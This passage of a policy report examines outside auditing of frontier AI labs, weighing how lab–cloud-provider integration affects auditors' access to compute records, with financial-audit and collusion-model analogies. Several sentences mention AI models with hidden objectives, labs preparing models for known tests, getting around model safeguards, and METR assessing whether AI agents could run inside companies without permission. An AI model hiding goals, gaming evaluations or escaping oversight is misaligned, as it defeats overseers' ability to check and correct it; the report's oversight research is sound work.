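Labs worry most openly about trade secrets. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, partly because they feared that embedded staff would pass secrets to rivals. Weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had said something similar.

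Anthropic and OpenAI dispute parts of the account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether the cuts were major. A contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

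Commercially sensitive information is hard to separate from safety information in practice, because the same fact can be both. For example, a rival who knew how much compute went into an unreleased model could judge how ambitious the lab's next product is, and an auditor could use the same figure to determine whether the lab had crossed a threshold that triggers extra safety work.

Security is a separate concern. Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to list seven ways in which outside access could go wrong:

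- an intruder steals the model
- someone reconstructs its abilities from its answers
- someone tampers with it
- someone learns to get around its safeguards
- an evaluator exposes information by accident
- an attacker steals an evaluator's login
- access continues after the work has ended

They rate these risks separately for six kinds of access, one of which is access to compute infrastructure. Google, which has an interest in how much outsiders may see, supported the project, but even keen supporters of auditing accept that the risks are real. The danger depends on the form of access. An auditor logged in to a training cluster might damage a run or leave a way in for hackers, which is not possible for an auditor who only receives a copy of the usage logs.

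Privacy concerns limit access to training data and customers' conversations in particular. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law restricts access to some datasets, and Goyal and colleagues point out that people can extract training data from a model through its ordinary interface. These concerns are weaker for billing records and power readings, which contain no conversations, but can still reveal a cloud provider's other customers if the lab shares a building with them.

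### Ways to make deep access safe

Company mergers offer one model, because a buyer has to study a rival's secrets before it knows whether the purchase will go ahead. The companies set up a "clean room", an isolated digital space for the sensitive files, and choose a "clean team", whose members may read the files but take no part in decisions where the knowledge would give them an unfair advantage. Brundage and colleagues propose similar arrangements for AI audits, along with monitored laptops, work on the lab's premises and penalties for auditors who leak. They also suggest dividing an audit so that no one sees everything, and using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share.

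Secure enclaves, the protected environments used in confidential computing, can shield both sides when an auditor tests a model, since the auditor never sees the weights and the lab never sees the test questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia H100 chips with PySyft, a software framework from the organisation OpenMined. So far they have done so only with small systems that are not in production.

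Some security measures would weaken the audit. Reuters reported a proposal to have lab employees observe embedded evaluators as they work. Brundage and colleagues instead want an environment where the lab can't watch or influence the tests, because a lab that knows the tests can prepare its models for them. Staff might also be reluctant to speak freely to an evaluator in front of a colleague.

Labs have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but it could leave an evaluator dependent on one client for most of its income. Hurel and colleagues recommend access with a fixed end date as a security principle, but this is awkward for a level-3 audit that has to monitor a lab for years. Regularly renewed logins would be a reasonable compromise.

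None of these measures settles what happens when a lab refuses. Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator to resolve these disputes quickly. If the lab has no good reason for refusing, they want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can when a client withholds evidence. This gives a lab a reason to cooperate only if the auditor can make the refusal public. METR's agreement with OpenAI guaranteed investigators a limited right to do so. They could always describe the general scope and terms of their work, including the questions they had not been allowed to pursue.

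## The argument that integration narrows access

Hugging Face's log of when the attack ended was useful because the company had no reason to protect OpenAI. A cloud provider's records could test a lab's account of a training run in the same way, but only if the provider has no reason to protect the lab. The case against integration is that ownership gives it one:

1. An auditor needs evidence that the lab did not produce.
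2. A separate cloud provider holds such evidence.
3. Common ownership, or a large stake, takes away the provider's independence.
4. Integration therefore costs the auditor a check.

Heim and colleagues made the case most directly in 2024. They wrote that a lab and cloud provider that are one firm or close partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit when AI development moves fast. Their examples were Google, OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. They wanted more outside scrutiny of such pairs and did not want labs to escape reporting by classing their computing as internal use. This matters to their whole plan because it relies on providers to monitor AI developers, much as banks monitor for money laundering.

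The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes the same plan. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the provider would verify the notice before granting access to the chips. The brief doesn't address cases where developer and provider are one company, which would then be verifying its own notice. Brundage and colleagues worry more about auditors' own ties, and want auditors to disclose every financial relationship with the companies they assess. Nobody appears to have documented a provider helping a lab deceive an auditor, so the argument rests on incentives and on experience in other industries.

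### What financial auditors ask of a bank

If a company says it has $200 million in the bank, its auditor could read the company's bank statements, but the company might have altered them, so the auditor writes to the bank. Accountants call the bank's reply an external confirmation, and the international standard for it is ISA 505. XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 505 External Confirmations* (2011), the national version published by New Zealand's External Reporting Board, treats evidence as more reliable when it comes from an independent source outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is in documentary form.

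The auditor has to control the whole exchange: deciding what to ask and whom, sending the request, and receiving the answer without the company handling it. A request can state the balance and ask the bank to confirm it, but a busy clerk may do so without checking. XRB therefore suggests a blank form on which the bank fills in the amount, although fewer recipients reply to those.

Under *AS 2310* (2023), a standard from the board that oversees auditors of US public companies (the PCAOB), auditors must by default either confirm cash with the third parties that hold it or look directly at those parties' records. The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows why. In June 2020 its auditor, EY, could not confirm €1.9 billion that Wirecard said it held in trust accounts. The two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money had nothing to lose by denying it, and they said that Wirecard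 was not their client and that the documents were false.

An auditor of training runs could send a similar blank form to Lambda, asking how many chips of each type it supplied to Anthropic and for how many hours each month. Anthropic could not alter the answer, and the auditor could compare it with the runs Anthropic had declared. Billing data, the most reliable compute records, would be enough. No audit rule yet makes such requests routine for compute.

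Auditors' practice of seeking confirmation from banks partly supports the claim that an auditor needs evidence from outside the lab. A bank's reply answers the auditor's whole question, but a compute confirmation would show only how much capacity the lab had, not how the lab used it.

### When the outsider is a relation

The PCAOB tells financial auditors to consider what they know about the "objectivity and freedom from bias" of any outside party they ask to confirm information, since a party with an incentive to mislead may send a false reply. If no suitable party exists, the auditor has to get the evidence another way.

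The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 550 Related Parties* (2025), the British version of ISA 550, defines a related party as anyone who controls or significantly influences the company, or whom the company controls or significantly influences, unless the accounting rules in force have their own definition. It treats related parties as not independent of each other, and warns that their relationships may create more opportunity for collusion and concealment and may make fraud easier to commit. If managers state in the accounts that a deal with a related party was on arm's-length terms, the auditor needs evidence for that claim.

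Google and Google DeepMind are plainly related parties, but it is less clear whether Amazon and Anthropic are. International accounting rules presume significant influence at 20% of the votes, and Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. But the same rules list other signs of influence, including large transactions between the companies, exchanges of managers and the supply of essential technical information. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion, and the FTC staff found that some partnerships between AI labs and cloud providers involved exchanges of employees and access to core technical knowledge. A cautious auditor could reasonably treat Amazon as a related party of Anthropic.

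That wouldn't disqualify Amazon's records. The FRC standard also says that many dealings between related parties are ordinary business and may carry no more risk than dealings between unrelated parties. The auditor has to understand the relationship and look harder where it creates a motive to mislead.

The strictest rule concerns the services that carry confirmations between auditors and banks. The PCAOB tells auditors not to use such a service if the audited company could override its controls, through ownership or otherwise. Google has that kind of power over its own data centres' records. Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives Anthropic no such power over Amazon's records, though Amazon might still want to protect Anthropic. By the standards of financial auditing, then, common ownership comes close to ruling a record out as independent evidence, while a minority stake is a reason to check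 the record against another source.

### A supervisor who can be bought

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), a working paper that a journal published the following year, offers a model of an outsider who might accept payment to stay silent. An owner employs a worker and a supervisor. Conditions are sometimes good, so that the worker can produce a lot with little effort, and sometimes bad. The worker always knows which conditions hold. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of them and sometimes learns nothing, and the owner can't tell whether a silent supervisor knows nothing or is hiding proof.

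When conditions are good, the worker wants the owner to think they might be bad, because the owner will then accept less output for the same pay. A supervisor with proof of good conditions can therefore take a bribe from the worker to hide it. The owner can prevent this by offering the supervisor a reward for the proof at least as large as the bribe the worker would pay. Supervision still has value, but it costs more, and the threat of collusion can reduce both the supervisor's effort and the information the owner receives.

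In an audit, the auditor and whatever authority backs it take the place of the owner in Tirole's model, the lab takes the worker's, and the cloud provider takes the supervisor's. Billing records fit the model well, because the supervisor in it can hide proof but cannot forge it. Telemetry fits less well, since whoever runs the machines could invent readings.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a lab tells its auditor that a run used 8 × 10²⁵ operations, but its cloud provider's records show 1.1 × 10²⁶. If the auditor sees the records, the lab will lose $3 billion through a delayed launch and lost customers, and there is a 25% chance that it will move its work elsewhere, which would cost the provider $1 billion in profit margin. The provider must pay a penalty if it withholds the records.

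Honesty costs a provider with no stake in the lab 25% of $1 billion, or $0.25 billion, so any larger penalty for dishonesty makes honesty cheaper. A provider that owns 9% of the lab also bears 9% of the lab's $3 billion loss, which adds $0.27 billion, so the penalty must exceed $0.52 billion. If one company owns both businesses, it bears the whole $3 billion loss but no longer risks its margin, because it would not move the work away from its own data centres.

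| Provider | Margin at risk | Share of the lab's loss | Penalty needed if the lab can't pay for silence | Penalty needed if it can pay freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | $0.25 billion | 0 | $0.25 billion | $3.25 billion |
| 9% stake | $0.25 billion | $0.27 billion | $0.52 billion | $3.25 billion |
| Same owner | 0 | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |

The argument changes if the lab can pay the provider to keep quiet, as in the last column. The lab will offer up to $3 billion, so the penalty must be at least $3 billion whoever owns the provider. It must be slightly higher for separate firms, because speaking up would also put the provider's margin at risk. Instead of paying cash, the lab could place a larger order, renew a contract early at a generous price, or sell the provider shares at a discount.

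How easily the lab and the provider can trade favours therefore matters as much as who owns whom. *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information* (1999) points out that Tirole's 1986 model assumed no transaction costs for side payments, while his 1992 version allowed for them. Suppose only 20 cents of each dollar the lab spends on favours benefits the provider. The lab's $3 billion is then worth $0.6 billion to a provider with no stake, and the penalty must reach $0.85 billion. A 9% stake leaves that figure unchanged, because the provider bears 9% of the $3 billion whether the lab spends the money on favours or loses it when the truth comes out. In this model, a minority stake gives the provider less reason to be honest only if the lab has no other way to pass it at least 9 cents of each dollar.

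A separate lab that wants its cloud provider to stay silent has to give something in return, which an outsider might notice, although the two companies negotiate often and over enormous sums and so would have plenty of chances to hide a favour. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider confirming the terms of complex or unusual deals that carry significant risk, including side agreements and suppliers' discounts. When one company owns both the lab and the cloud provider, the lab doesn't have to pay for silence, so there is no unusual discount to find.

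The figures in the table are also what the provider must expect to pay on average. If officials discovered its silence only one time in ten, the fines would have to be ten times as large: $2.5 billion with no stake, $5.2 billion with a 9% stake and $30 billion under one owner. A $30 billion fine is hard to imagine, which is a good reason to doubt that penalties alone could make an integrated company's records trustworthy.

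Punishing the lab more harshly can make collusion harder to prevent. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) shows that raising a manager's punishment also raises the bribe the manager may offer an auditor. In the example, an extra $2 billion fine on the lab would raise the penalty needed from $0.52 billion to $0.70 billion for the provider with a 9% stake, and from $3 billion to $5 billion for the single owner. The paper also distinguishes internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who cost money but don't collude. An integrated firm's data-centre staff resemble internal auditors.

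### When the plant pays its own auditor

The model assumes that people respond to financial incentives. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested whether auditors do. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which required heavily polluting factories to submit an audit each year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent the results to the regulator.

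The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors evidently did not take them all.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. At 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the rules in four ways:

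- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

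The other 240 plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of these plants so that the researchers could compare reports with actual pollution under both systems. The difference is clearest for soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the table gives the share of readings just inside it, between 75% and 100% of the limit.

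| System | Auditors' reports | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment and central pay | 39% | 14% |

Auditors hired by the plants reported 7% of plants above the soot limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within legal limits. The new rules cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

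In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, accounted for most of the fall.

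The experiment strongly supports the idea that a financial tie to the audited company can corrupt a report, even where auditors can lose their licence for lying. It is most relevant to how labs choose and pay their outside auditors, but it is weaker evidence about cloud providers. Gujarat's auditors depended on fees, and no one in the experiment owned shares in a plant. The auditors were also small firms that sold reports for a few hundred dollars, whereas Amazon and Microsoft have far more to lose if they are caught lying. The researchers caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

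The remedy is also harder to apply to AI labs. A regulator can send any qualified engineer to a factory, but the records of a training run exist only where the lab ran it, so nobody can assign the record-keeper at random. An engineer also can't return two weeks later and measure the run again. The researchers changed four things at once, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. The evidence is clearest for paying auditors for accuracy. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when that pay began, although the timing was not random.

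The result also partly supports defenders of integration. The same firms became much more honest once their incentives changed, which suggests that checks on an integrated company could improve its reporting without a breakup.

### If auditors don't see the records anyway

Cloud providers promise their customers confidentiality, and outside auditors today rely mostly on what the lab shows them. METR's investigators, for example, worked almost entirely from material that OpenAI supplied. If auditors don't see a provider's records, a merger can't reduce their access to those records.

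Banks also owe their customers confidentiality, so auditors ask the company being audited to authorise their requests to its bank. XRB notes that a bank may answer only if the request carries this authorisation. If the company refuses, the auditor has to ask for its reasons, look for evidence that they are valid, and try to find the information elsewhere. An unreasonable refusal may itself be a sign of fraud, and the auditor must report it to the company's board or whoever else oversees its managers.

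A lab could similarly authorise its provider to give auditors records of the chips and hours it used, without any of the code or data that the provider has promised not to inspect. Confidentiality therefore explains why auditors don't have these records now, but they could get them with the lab's permission. The records would be much more valuable if audit rules or laws made such requests routine.

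The objection does refute any claim that integration has already set auditors back a great deal, because they have mostly lost the option of a check they were not using. With a separate provider, though, an auditor also learns something from a refusal, because the lab has to explain why it doesn't want an outsider to answer. When Google's own staff hold the records, the auditor would have to ask Google and rely on its word again.

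### Dependence without shares

A provider can depend heavily on a lab that it doesn't own. SpaceX has no stake in Anthropic but gets about a quarter of its revenue from Anthropic, under a contract that either side can end at short notice from 2027. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic, but its contract guarantees Amazon a minimum.

In the model, this could reverse the usual ranking. If honesty costs the lab $3 billion, Amazon's share of the loss as a shareholder is about $0.44 billion, which is roughly its whole cost because its contract protects its margin. If SpaceX faced a 50% risk of losing $2 billion of margin, honesty would have an expected cost to it of $1 billion, more than twice Amazon's. The SpaceX figures are invented, but they describe a plausible position for any provider with one dominant customer and no long commitment.

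Amazon's shares in OpenAI do little to offset its loss on Anthropic. If each dollar Anthropic lost went to OpenAI, Amazon would lose 14.6 cents on its Anthropic shares and regain about 2 cents on the OpenAI shares it bought with its first payment.

This objection badly weakens the argument as it applies to minority stakes. Ownership is one of several sources of dependence, so an auditor would do better to consider everything a provider could lose, not only who holds shares.

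The objection has less force against common ownership. If a lab has five separate suppliers, an auditor has five sets of records and can rely most on the supplier with the least at stake. The lab could hide the total only if all five stayed silent. If a lab runs entirely on its owner's machines, the auditor can't choose among suppliers in this way.

### Evidence from outside the site

Large-scale AI training is hard to hide because it needs big computing clusters in physical buildings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives this as one reason to check AI developers through their compute. It also notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. If outsiders can count the chips or measure electricity use, they may not need the provider at all, and it matters less who owns the site.

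Three sources are available in principle. Chip sales show how many chips a company could have. Electricity records show how much power a site drew and when. Satellite images show buildings, substations and cooling equipment, from which an analyst can estimate the most power the site could use.

A site's computation is simple to estimate from its power draw. If a site draws 140 megawatts when fully loaded and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site holds about 100,000 chips. If each chip has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 35% of it, the site performs about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. An auditor could conclude that nobody trained a model requiring 10²⁷ operations there in that time. If the lab claimed to have only 50,000 chips at the site, the auditor would know that the claim didn't match the power draw.

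Smaller discrepancies would go undetected. In a year, 100,000 chips supply 36.5 million chip-days, so an estimate accurate to within 20% could be off by 7.3 million. The 40,000-chip run in the earlier example needed half that, so an undeclared run of that size would fall within the margin of error. Detecting it would require an estimate accurate to within about 10%.

Outsiders also have weaker evidence about some integrated companies than about labs that rent. Nvidia has records of the chips it sells, but Google designs its own TPUs and installs many of them in its own data centres without selling them. The manufacturers know roughly how many chips they delivered, but they owe Google confidentiality. Heim and colleagues suggest a registry in which companies would have to report every sale and transfer of advanced chips. It would help with Google's chips only if it also covered those a company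 makes for itself.

The electricity company is the best independent source here, because it meters the site for billing and usually has no stake in any lab. An auditor could send it the same kind of blank form that financial auditors send to a bank, whether or not the lab owns the site. The company's records have gaps, though. xAI ran its first Memphis data centre partly on its own gas turbines, and a grid company's bill doesn't cover power the customer generates. A lab could also rent more capacity in another country, a loophole that the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions for checks that depend on tracing hardware.

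None of these sources shows who was using the chips or for what. SpaceX trains Grok and rents machines to Anthropic in Memphis, and a satellite image of the roof looks the same for either use. Google's data centres likewise serve its own lab and thousands of outside customers. An auditor could tell from an electricity bill how heavily one of those buildings was used in a given month, but only Google's records would show how much of that use went to training Gemini.

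## The argument that integration widens access

Google could show an auditor its records of Gemini's training without asking another company. Anthropic couldn't do the same for a building that Amazon runs. The case for integration starts from this difference:

1. A lab can open to an auditor only what it controls.
2. A lab that rents chips doesn't control the provider's buildings, detailed telemetry or chip designs, and a lab with several suppliers has to collect records from each of them.
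3. A firm that owns both the lab and its data centres controls all of this, and can admit an auditor with one agreement.
4. Integration therefore widens what a firm can show an auditor.

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument. Brundage and colleagues come closest, because they want auditors to examine a company as a whole, including how much computing hardware it has, how well it protects that hardware and how it divides it between projects. But they discuss what an audit should cover, not who should own the data centres. Heim and colleagues treat in-house providers as a complication for regulators. The rules of financial auditing support the claim about renting. The claim that one owner means one agreement and the conclusion are this report's reconstructions.

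### What a lab can open by itself

An auditor who sees only part of a company can assess that part correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a lab whose public service is well defended while the machines that store its model weights are exposed. If the lab rents those machines, the provider is responsible for the locks, the guards and much of the network, so the lab can't prove by itself that they work.

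There is also some indirect evidence that control of a system brings access to it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews audits of AI system integration, the fitting of AI components into a larger system. Nearly 75% of the audits took an internal approach, and only a quarter discussed explicit vendor involvement. According to the review, internal audits may be so common because insiders have the access the work requires. But companies also have other reasons to audit themselves, such as cost and secrecy.

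The argument overstates how much control a lab loses by renting. The lab controls its weights, training data, code and staff wherever the chips are, and these can matter more to an auditor than the building. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. A lab that rents could also give auditors access to its weights and training data.

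The lab also has its own records of the jobs it runs. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the prospectus passage in Tom's Hardware, so it presumably tracks work across all its suppliers in one place. Its accounts already break out the cost of serving customers, which was $2.38 billion of a total compute and infrastructure bill of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic can't by itself give an auditor access to the evidence needed to test those records, such as the providers' own readings of power and network traffic.

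An integrated firm also doesn't control everything. SpaceX owns its Memphis data centres but buys the chips from Nvidia, so it can't show an auditor how they are designed, as Google can with its TPUs. Both companies also rent machines to others. An auditor of Grok who read the power meters for SpaceX's whole Memphis site would learn something about Anthropic's work there, so SpaceX might need Anthropic's consent.

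A shareholding doesn't create unified control. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, but Mint reports that Amazon has no board seat or board observer, and nothing suggests that Anthropic has any say in how Amazon runs its data centres. Each would have to persuade the other to admit an auditor. The argument therefore supports full ownership, not the more common tied partnerships.

### One training run, audited twice

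Suppose an auditor wants to check a lab's claim that a training run took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. In one case, the lab's parent company owns all the data centres. In the other, the lab rents from four of the companies that supply Anthropic. It trains on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and generates reinforcement learning rollouts on Nvidia chips from Microsoft and SpaceX. The suppliers and chips are real, but the run is invented.

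Public accounts of Anthropic's contracts cover prices, dates and termination, but not auditors' rights or confidentiality. Several steps in the table are therefore inferences from ordinary commercial practice.

| Step | One firm owns the lab and data centres | Lab rents from four suppliers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the machines | One inventory | The lab's contracts with each supplier | Main suppliers documented; inventory inferred |
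| Get permission | One agreement with the owner | The lab's agreement and up to four consents | Inferred |
| Count chip-hours | Internal allocation records | Four sets of invoices, which the lab already holds | Billing records documented; freedom to share them inferred |
| Read telemetry | The owner's monitoring systems | Four providers' monitoring systems | Who holds telemetry documented; terms of release inferred |
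| Examine code, data and weights | The firm's own files | The lab's own files | Documented |
| Inspect the machines | One host | Four hosts, and any landlords or contractors | Inferred |
| Check the report for secrets | One company | Up to five companies | Lab's review documented; providers' review inferred |

An auditor's work is nearly the same for an integrated lab and one that rents, until the auditor needs telemetry. A lab that rents can show its invoices, perhaps with the prices blacked out, and its own training logs. To get the telemetry, the auditor needs each provider to agree on which chips and dates the request covers, how to keep other customers' data out of it, and who may see the result. The providers also have secrets to protect, such as how often their chips fail and how full their data centres are. Since Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with one another, the auditor would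 also have to keep each one's records from the others.

Different record formats also add to an auditor's work, because the four suppliers in the example use three families of chips, each with its own counters and peak rate. The classifier that detected training from nine counters on Nvidia chips wouldn't work unchanged on a TPU. An integrated firm that uses one kind of chip avoids this problem, though Google has both Nvidia chips and its own in its data centres.

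Negotiating with five companies also takes time, and the first provider may delete its detailed telemetry before the last one consents. An owner could order its staff to preserve everything on the day the auditor asks.

Some refusals leave the auditor with much more uncertainty than others. Suppose the lab attributes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to Amazon's chips, 3.5 × 10²⁵ to Google's, 2 × 10²⁵ to Microsoft's and 1.5 × 10²⁵ to SpaceX's, all at 35% utilisation. If only SpaceX withholds telemetry, the auditor can still use its invoices and assume that utilisation was between 20% and 50%. The total then lies between 1.04 × 10²⁶ and 1.16 × 10²⁶, which is close enough for most purposes. If Amazon and Google both refuse, the total could be anywhere from 0.78 × 10²⁶ to 1.42 × 10²⁶, and the auditor can't say whether the run passed 10²⁶ operations.

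### Reports on a service organisation

Financial auditors face the same difficulty when a company outsources part of its bookkeeping. If another firm runs the payroll, that firm holds records the company's auditor needs but can't simply demand. The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 402* (2018), the British version of ISA 402, covers these cases and uses the term "service organisation" for the outside firm.

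Under the standard, an auditor who can't learn enough from the company can obtain a report on the service organisation's controls, ask the service organisation for specific information through the company, visit it, or have another auditor do the work there. Whether the auditor has a right to see the records may depend on the contract between the two firms. If the necessary evidence exists only at the service organisation and the auditor can't get it, the auditor must qualify the opinion on the accounts or decline to give one.

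This is good support for the claim that renting puts evidence beyond a lab's control. It also weakens the case for integration, because companies can get their accounts audited by agreeing on access in their contracts with payroll firms, without buying those firms.

#### What the reports certify

A service organisation with many customers can hire an independent auditor, called a service auditor, to write one report for all of them instead of having each customer's auditor visit separately. A type 1 report gives the service auditor's opinion on whether the managers have described their system accurately and designed suitable controls, usually as of a single date. A type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, and lists the tests and their results. In the United States, accountants call the equivalent reports on controls over financial reporting SOC 1 reports.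 SOC 2 reports cover matters such as security and confidentiality.

Suppose a cloud provider commissions a type 2 report on the system that meters chip-hours. The service auditor might sample 60 rentals between January and September, compare the billed hours with logs of which machines the customers had, and find one error. The report would show that the meter was reliable, but not how many hours any customer used. A lab's auditor would combine the report with the lab's invoices, which are probably right if the meter worked.

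Three features of these reports would matter for a training run:

- **Dates.** A report that ends in September is no evidence about a run from October to December unless the auditor does further work.
- **Subcontractors.** A service auditor may leave a subcontractor's controls out of the report. Google rents capacity from SpaceX, for example. If a lab's job ran on those machines, the lab's auditor might need separate evidence about SpaceX.
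- **The customer's own controls.** A provider may assume that customers protect their accounts. If an intruder used the lab's account to run a job, an accurate meter would still charge the hours to the lab.

#### Could a cloud provider report on one customer's compute?

Controls over chip-hour records probably fall within the ordinary scope of a service-organisation report, because chip-hours determine the invoice and so affect the customer's accounts. Utilisation and job type are harder to cover. Where a provider charges by the hour, neither changes the bill, so it has had less reason to build strong controls over those readings. The service auditor would also need an agreed definition of training, which is hard to settle because reinforcement learning is difficult to recognise.

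A type 2 report still wouldn't give a total for one lab. But the standard also lets a service auditor test one customer's transactions and balances, using procedures that both companies and both their auditors agree on. For a training run, the service auditor could recalculate the lab's chip-hours from machine logs and report the figure without giving the lab's auditor access to the provider's systems. No cloud provider appears to have issued such a report on a training run.

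Integration still looks attractive because fewer parties would have to agree on the procedures. A lab with four providers would need agreement among ten parties: itself, its auditor, the four providers and their four service auditors. An integrated firm and its auditor could settle the same questions between themselves. Using separate providers creates another independence problem, since each provider chooses and usually pays its own service auditor. The Financial Reporting Council requires the customer's auditor to be satisfied that the service auditor is competent and independent of the provider.

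### A firm that can open everything may open very little

OpenAI controlled the transcripts and staff that outside investigators needed after the Hugging Face attack, yet it limited the investigators to six days and seven agreed questions. Owning a data centre as well wouldn't have led it to grant more access. The argument therefore can't be used to predict how much access auditors will get. The narrower conclusion still holds, because it concerns only what a firm is able to grant.

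That ability matters when a regulator, an insurer or a large customer insists on a full audit, because an integrated firm could comply. A lab that rents its computing might agree to the audit and still fail to deliver it because a provider such as Amazon refused. The lab could also use the provider as an excuse, since an auditor can't easily tell whether the provider refused or the lab never seriously asked.

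A single owner can also refuse an auditor everything at once, but having several suppliers usually doesn't prevent this, because the providers owe the lab confidentiality and can't answer if the lab refuses. Suppose that each company, whether lab or provider, has an 80% chance of agreeing to an audit and decides independently. An integrated firm then opens all its records 80% of the time and none 20% of the time. If the lab instead uses four outside suppliers, the auditor gets complete records only when all five companies agree, which happens 33% of the time, and still gets nothing about 20% of the time.

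Separate suppliers would protect the auditor if they could answer without the lab's permission, because all four would refuse together in only about one in 600 audits. So the advantage of having several suppliers depends on the auditor having a legal or contractual right to approach them directly.

### More secrets under one roof

An integrated firm may be less willing to agree to outside access than a lab that rents its computing power, because an auditor might see its chip designs, the layout of its data centres and the work of its cloud customers as well as the model. Hurel and colleagues mention a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software behind the company's AI supercomputers. They also rate two risks of giving evaluators access to compute infrastructure as high: an attacker could steal an evaluator's login, and access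 could continue after the work ends. They note that infrastructure access is the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

In the earlier example, the auditor would have a better chance of getting complete records from the four suppliers only if the integrated firm became so secretive that it agreed less than 33% of the time. A company that designs its own chips could become that secretive, but a copy of the usage logs would avoid most of these dangers.

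Integration also makes the safeguards easier to organise. Hurel and colleagues assign each of their proposed safeguards either to the developer or to the developer and evaluator jointly, and give cloud providers no separate role. That division suits an integrated firm, which can cancel an evaluator's login and check the building's logs itself. A lab that rents computing would often need its cloud provider to do these things.

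### Complete records from a single author

The most serious objection is that an integrated firm's records may be complete but still lack independent confirmation. Financial auditing supports this objection. According to the Financial Reporting Council, a service organisation's confirmation can be reliable evidence when it corroborates records the customer keeps independently. Without those records, the confirmation only repeats the service organisation's own records and isn't reliable evidence on its own. A lab's job logs and its provider's meter readings can corroborate each other, but their agreement is much weaker evidence when one firm produces both.

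Defenders of integration can reply that one firm is easier to hold responsible because it is clear who must explain any discrepancy. If an auditor finds 3 × 10²⁵ unexplained operations, an integrated firm has to account for them, whereas a lab with four suppliers can blame a faulty meter at one of them, and that supplier can blame the lab's logs. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company's failure to account for its own compute is itself a warning that it either doesn't understand its own activities or is misleading the auditor.

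The reply is weaker than it looks because a company can be held responsible for records kept by a firm it doesn't own. A company that outsources its bookkeeping, for example, remains fully responsible for its accounts. Regulators could likewise make a lab answer for its suppliers' compute records, which would give the lab good reason to demand accurate ones.

Integration does help if the owner lets the auditor take measurements. An auditor needs the site operator's consent to put a meter on a building's power supply or a probe on a single chip, and an integrated firm can give that consent for all its sites at once. Brundage and colleagues also suggest data diodes, devices that let information leave a data centre but not enter it. A diode could send the auditor a small, agreed stream of readings without letting anyone send commands to the machines through it. The auditor would have a record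 that the firm hadn't written, but only for the sites where the firm had allowed the equipment.

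## Access at integrated and independent labs compared

Outside assessors would have seen less at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI than at OpenAI and Anthropic if integration narrowed access, and more if it widened access. Neither argument strictly implies how much a lab will show, but if ownership mattered a great deal in practice, the 2025 and 2026 assessments should show some sign of it.

Meta counts as integrated because it trains its models largely in its own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent computing capacity, and they are independent only in the sense that no cloud provider owns them outright.

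### Who assessed the five labs

The fairest comparison comes from a pilot in which METR, a non-profit, followed the same procedure at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents could start running inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.

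METR describes the same basic access at all four companies, although two own their data centres and two mostly rent. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, and METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

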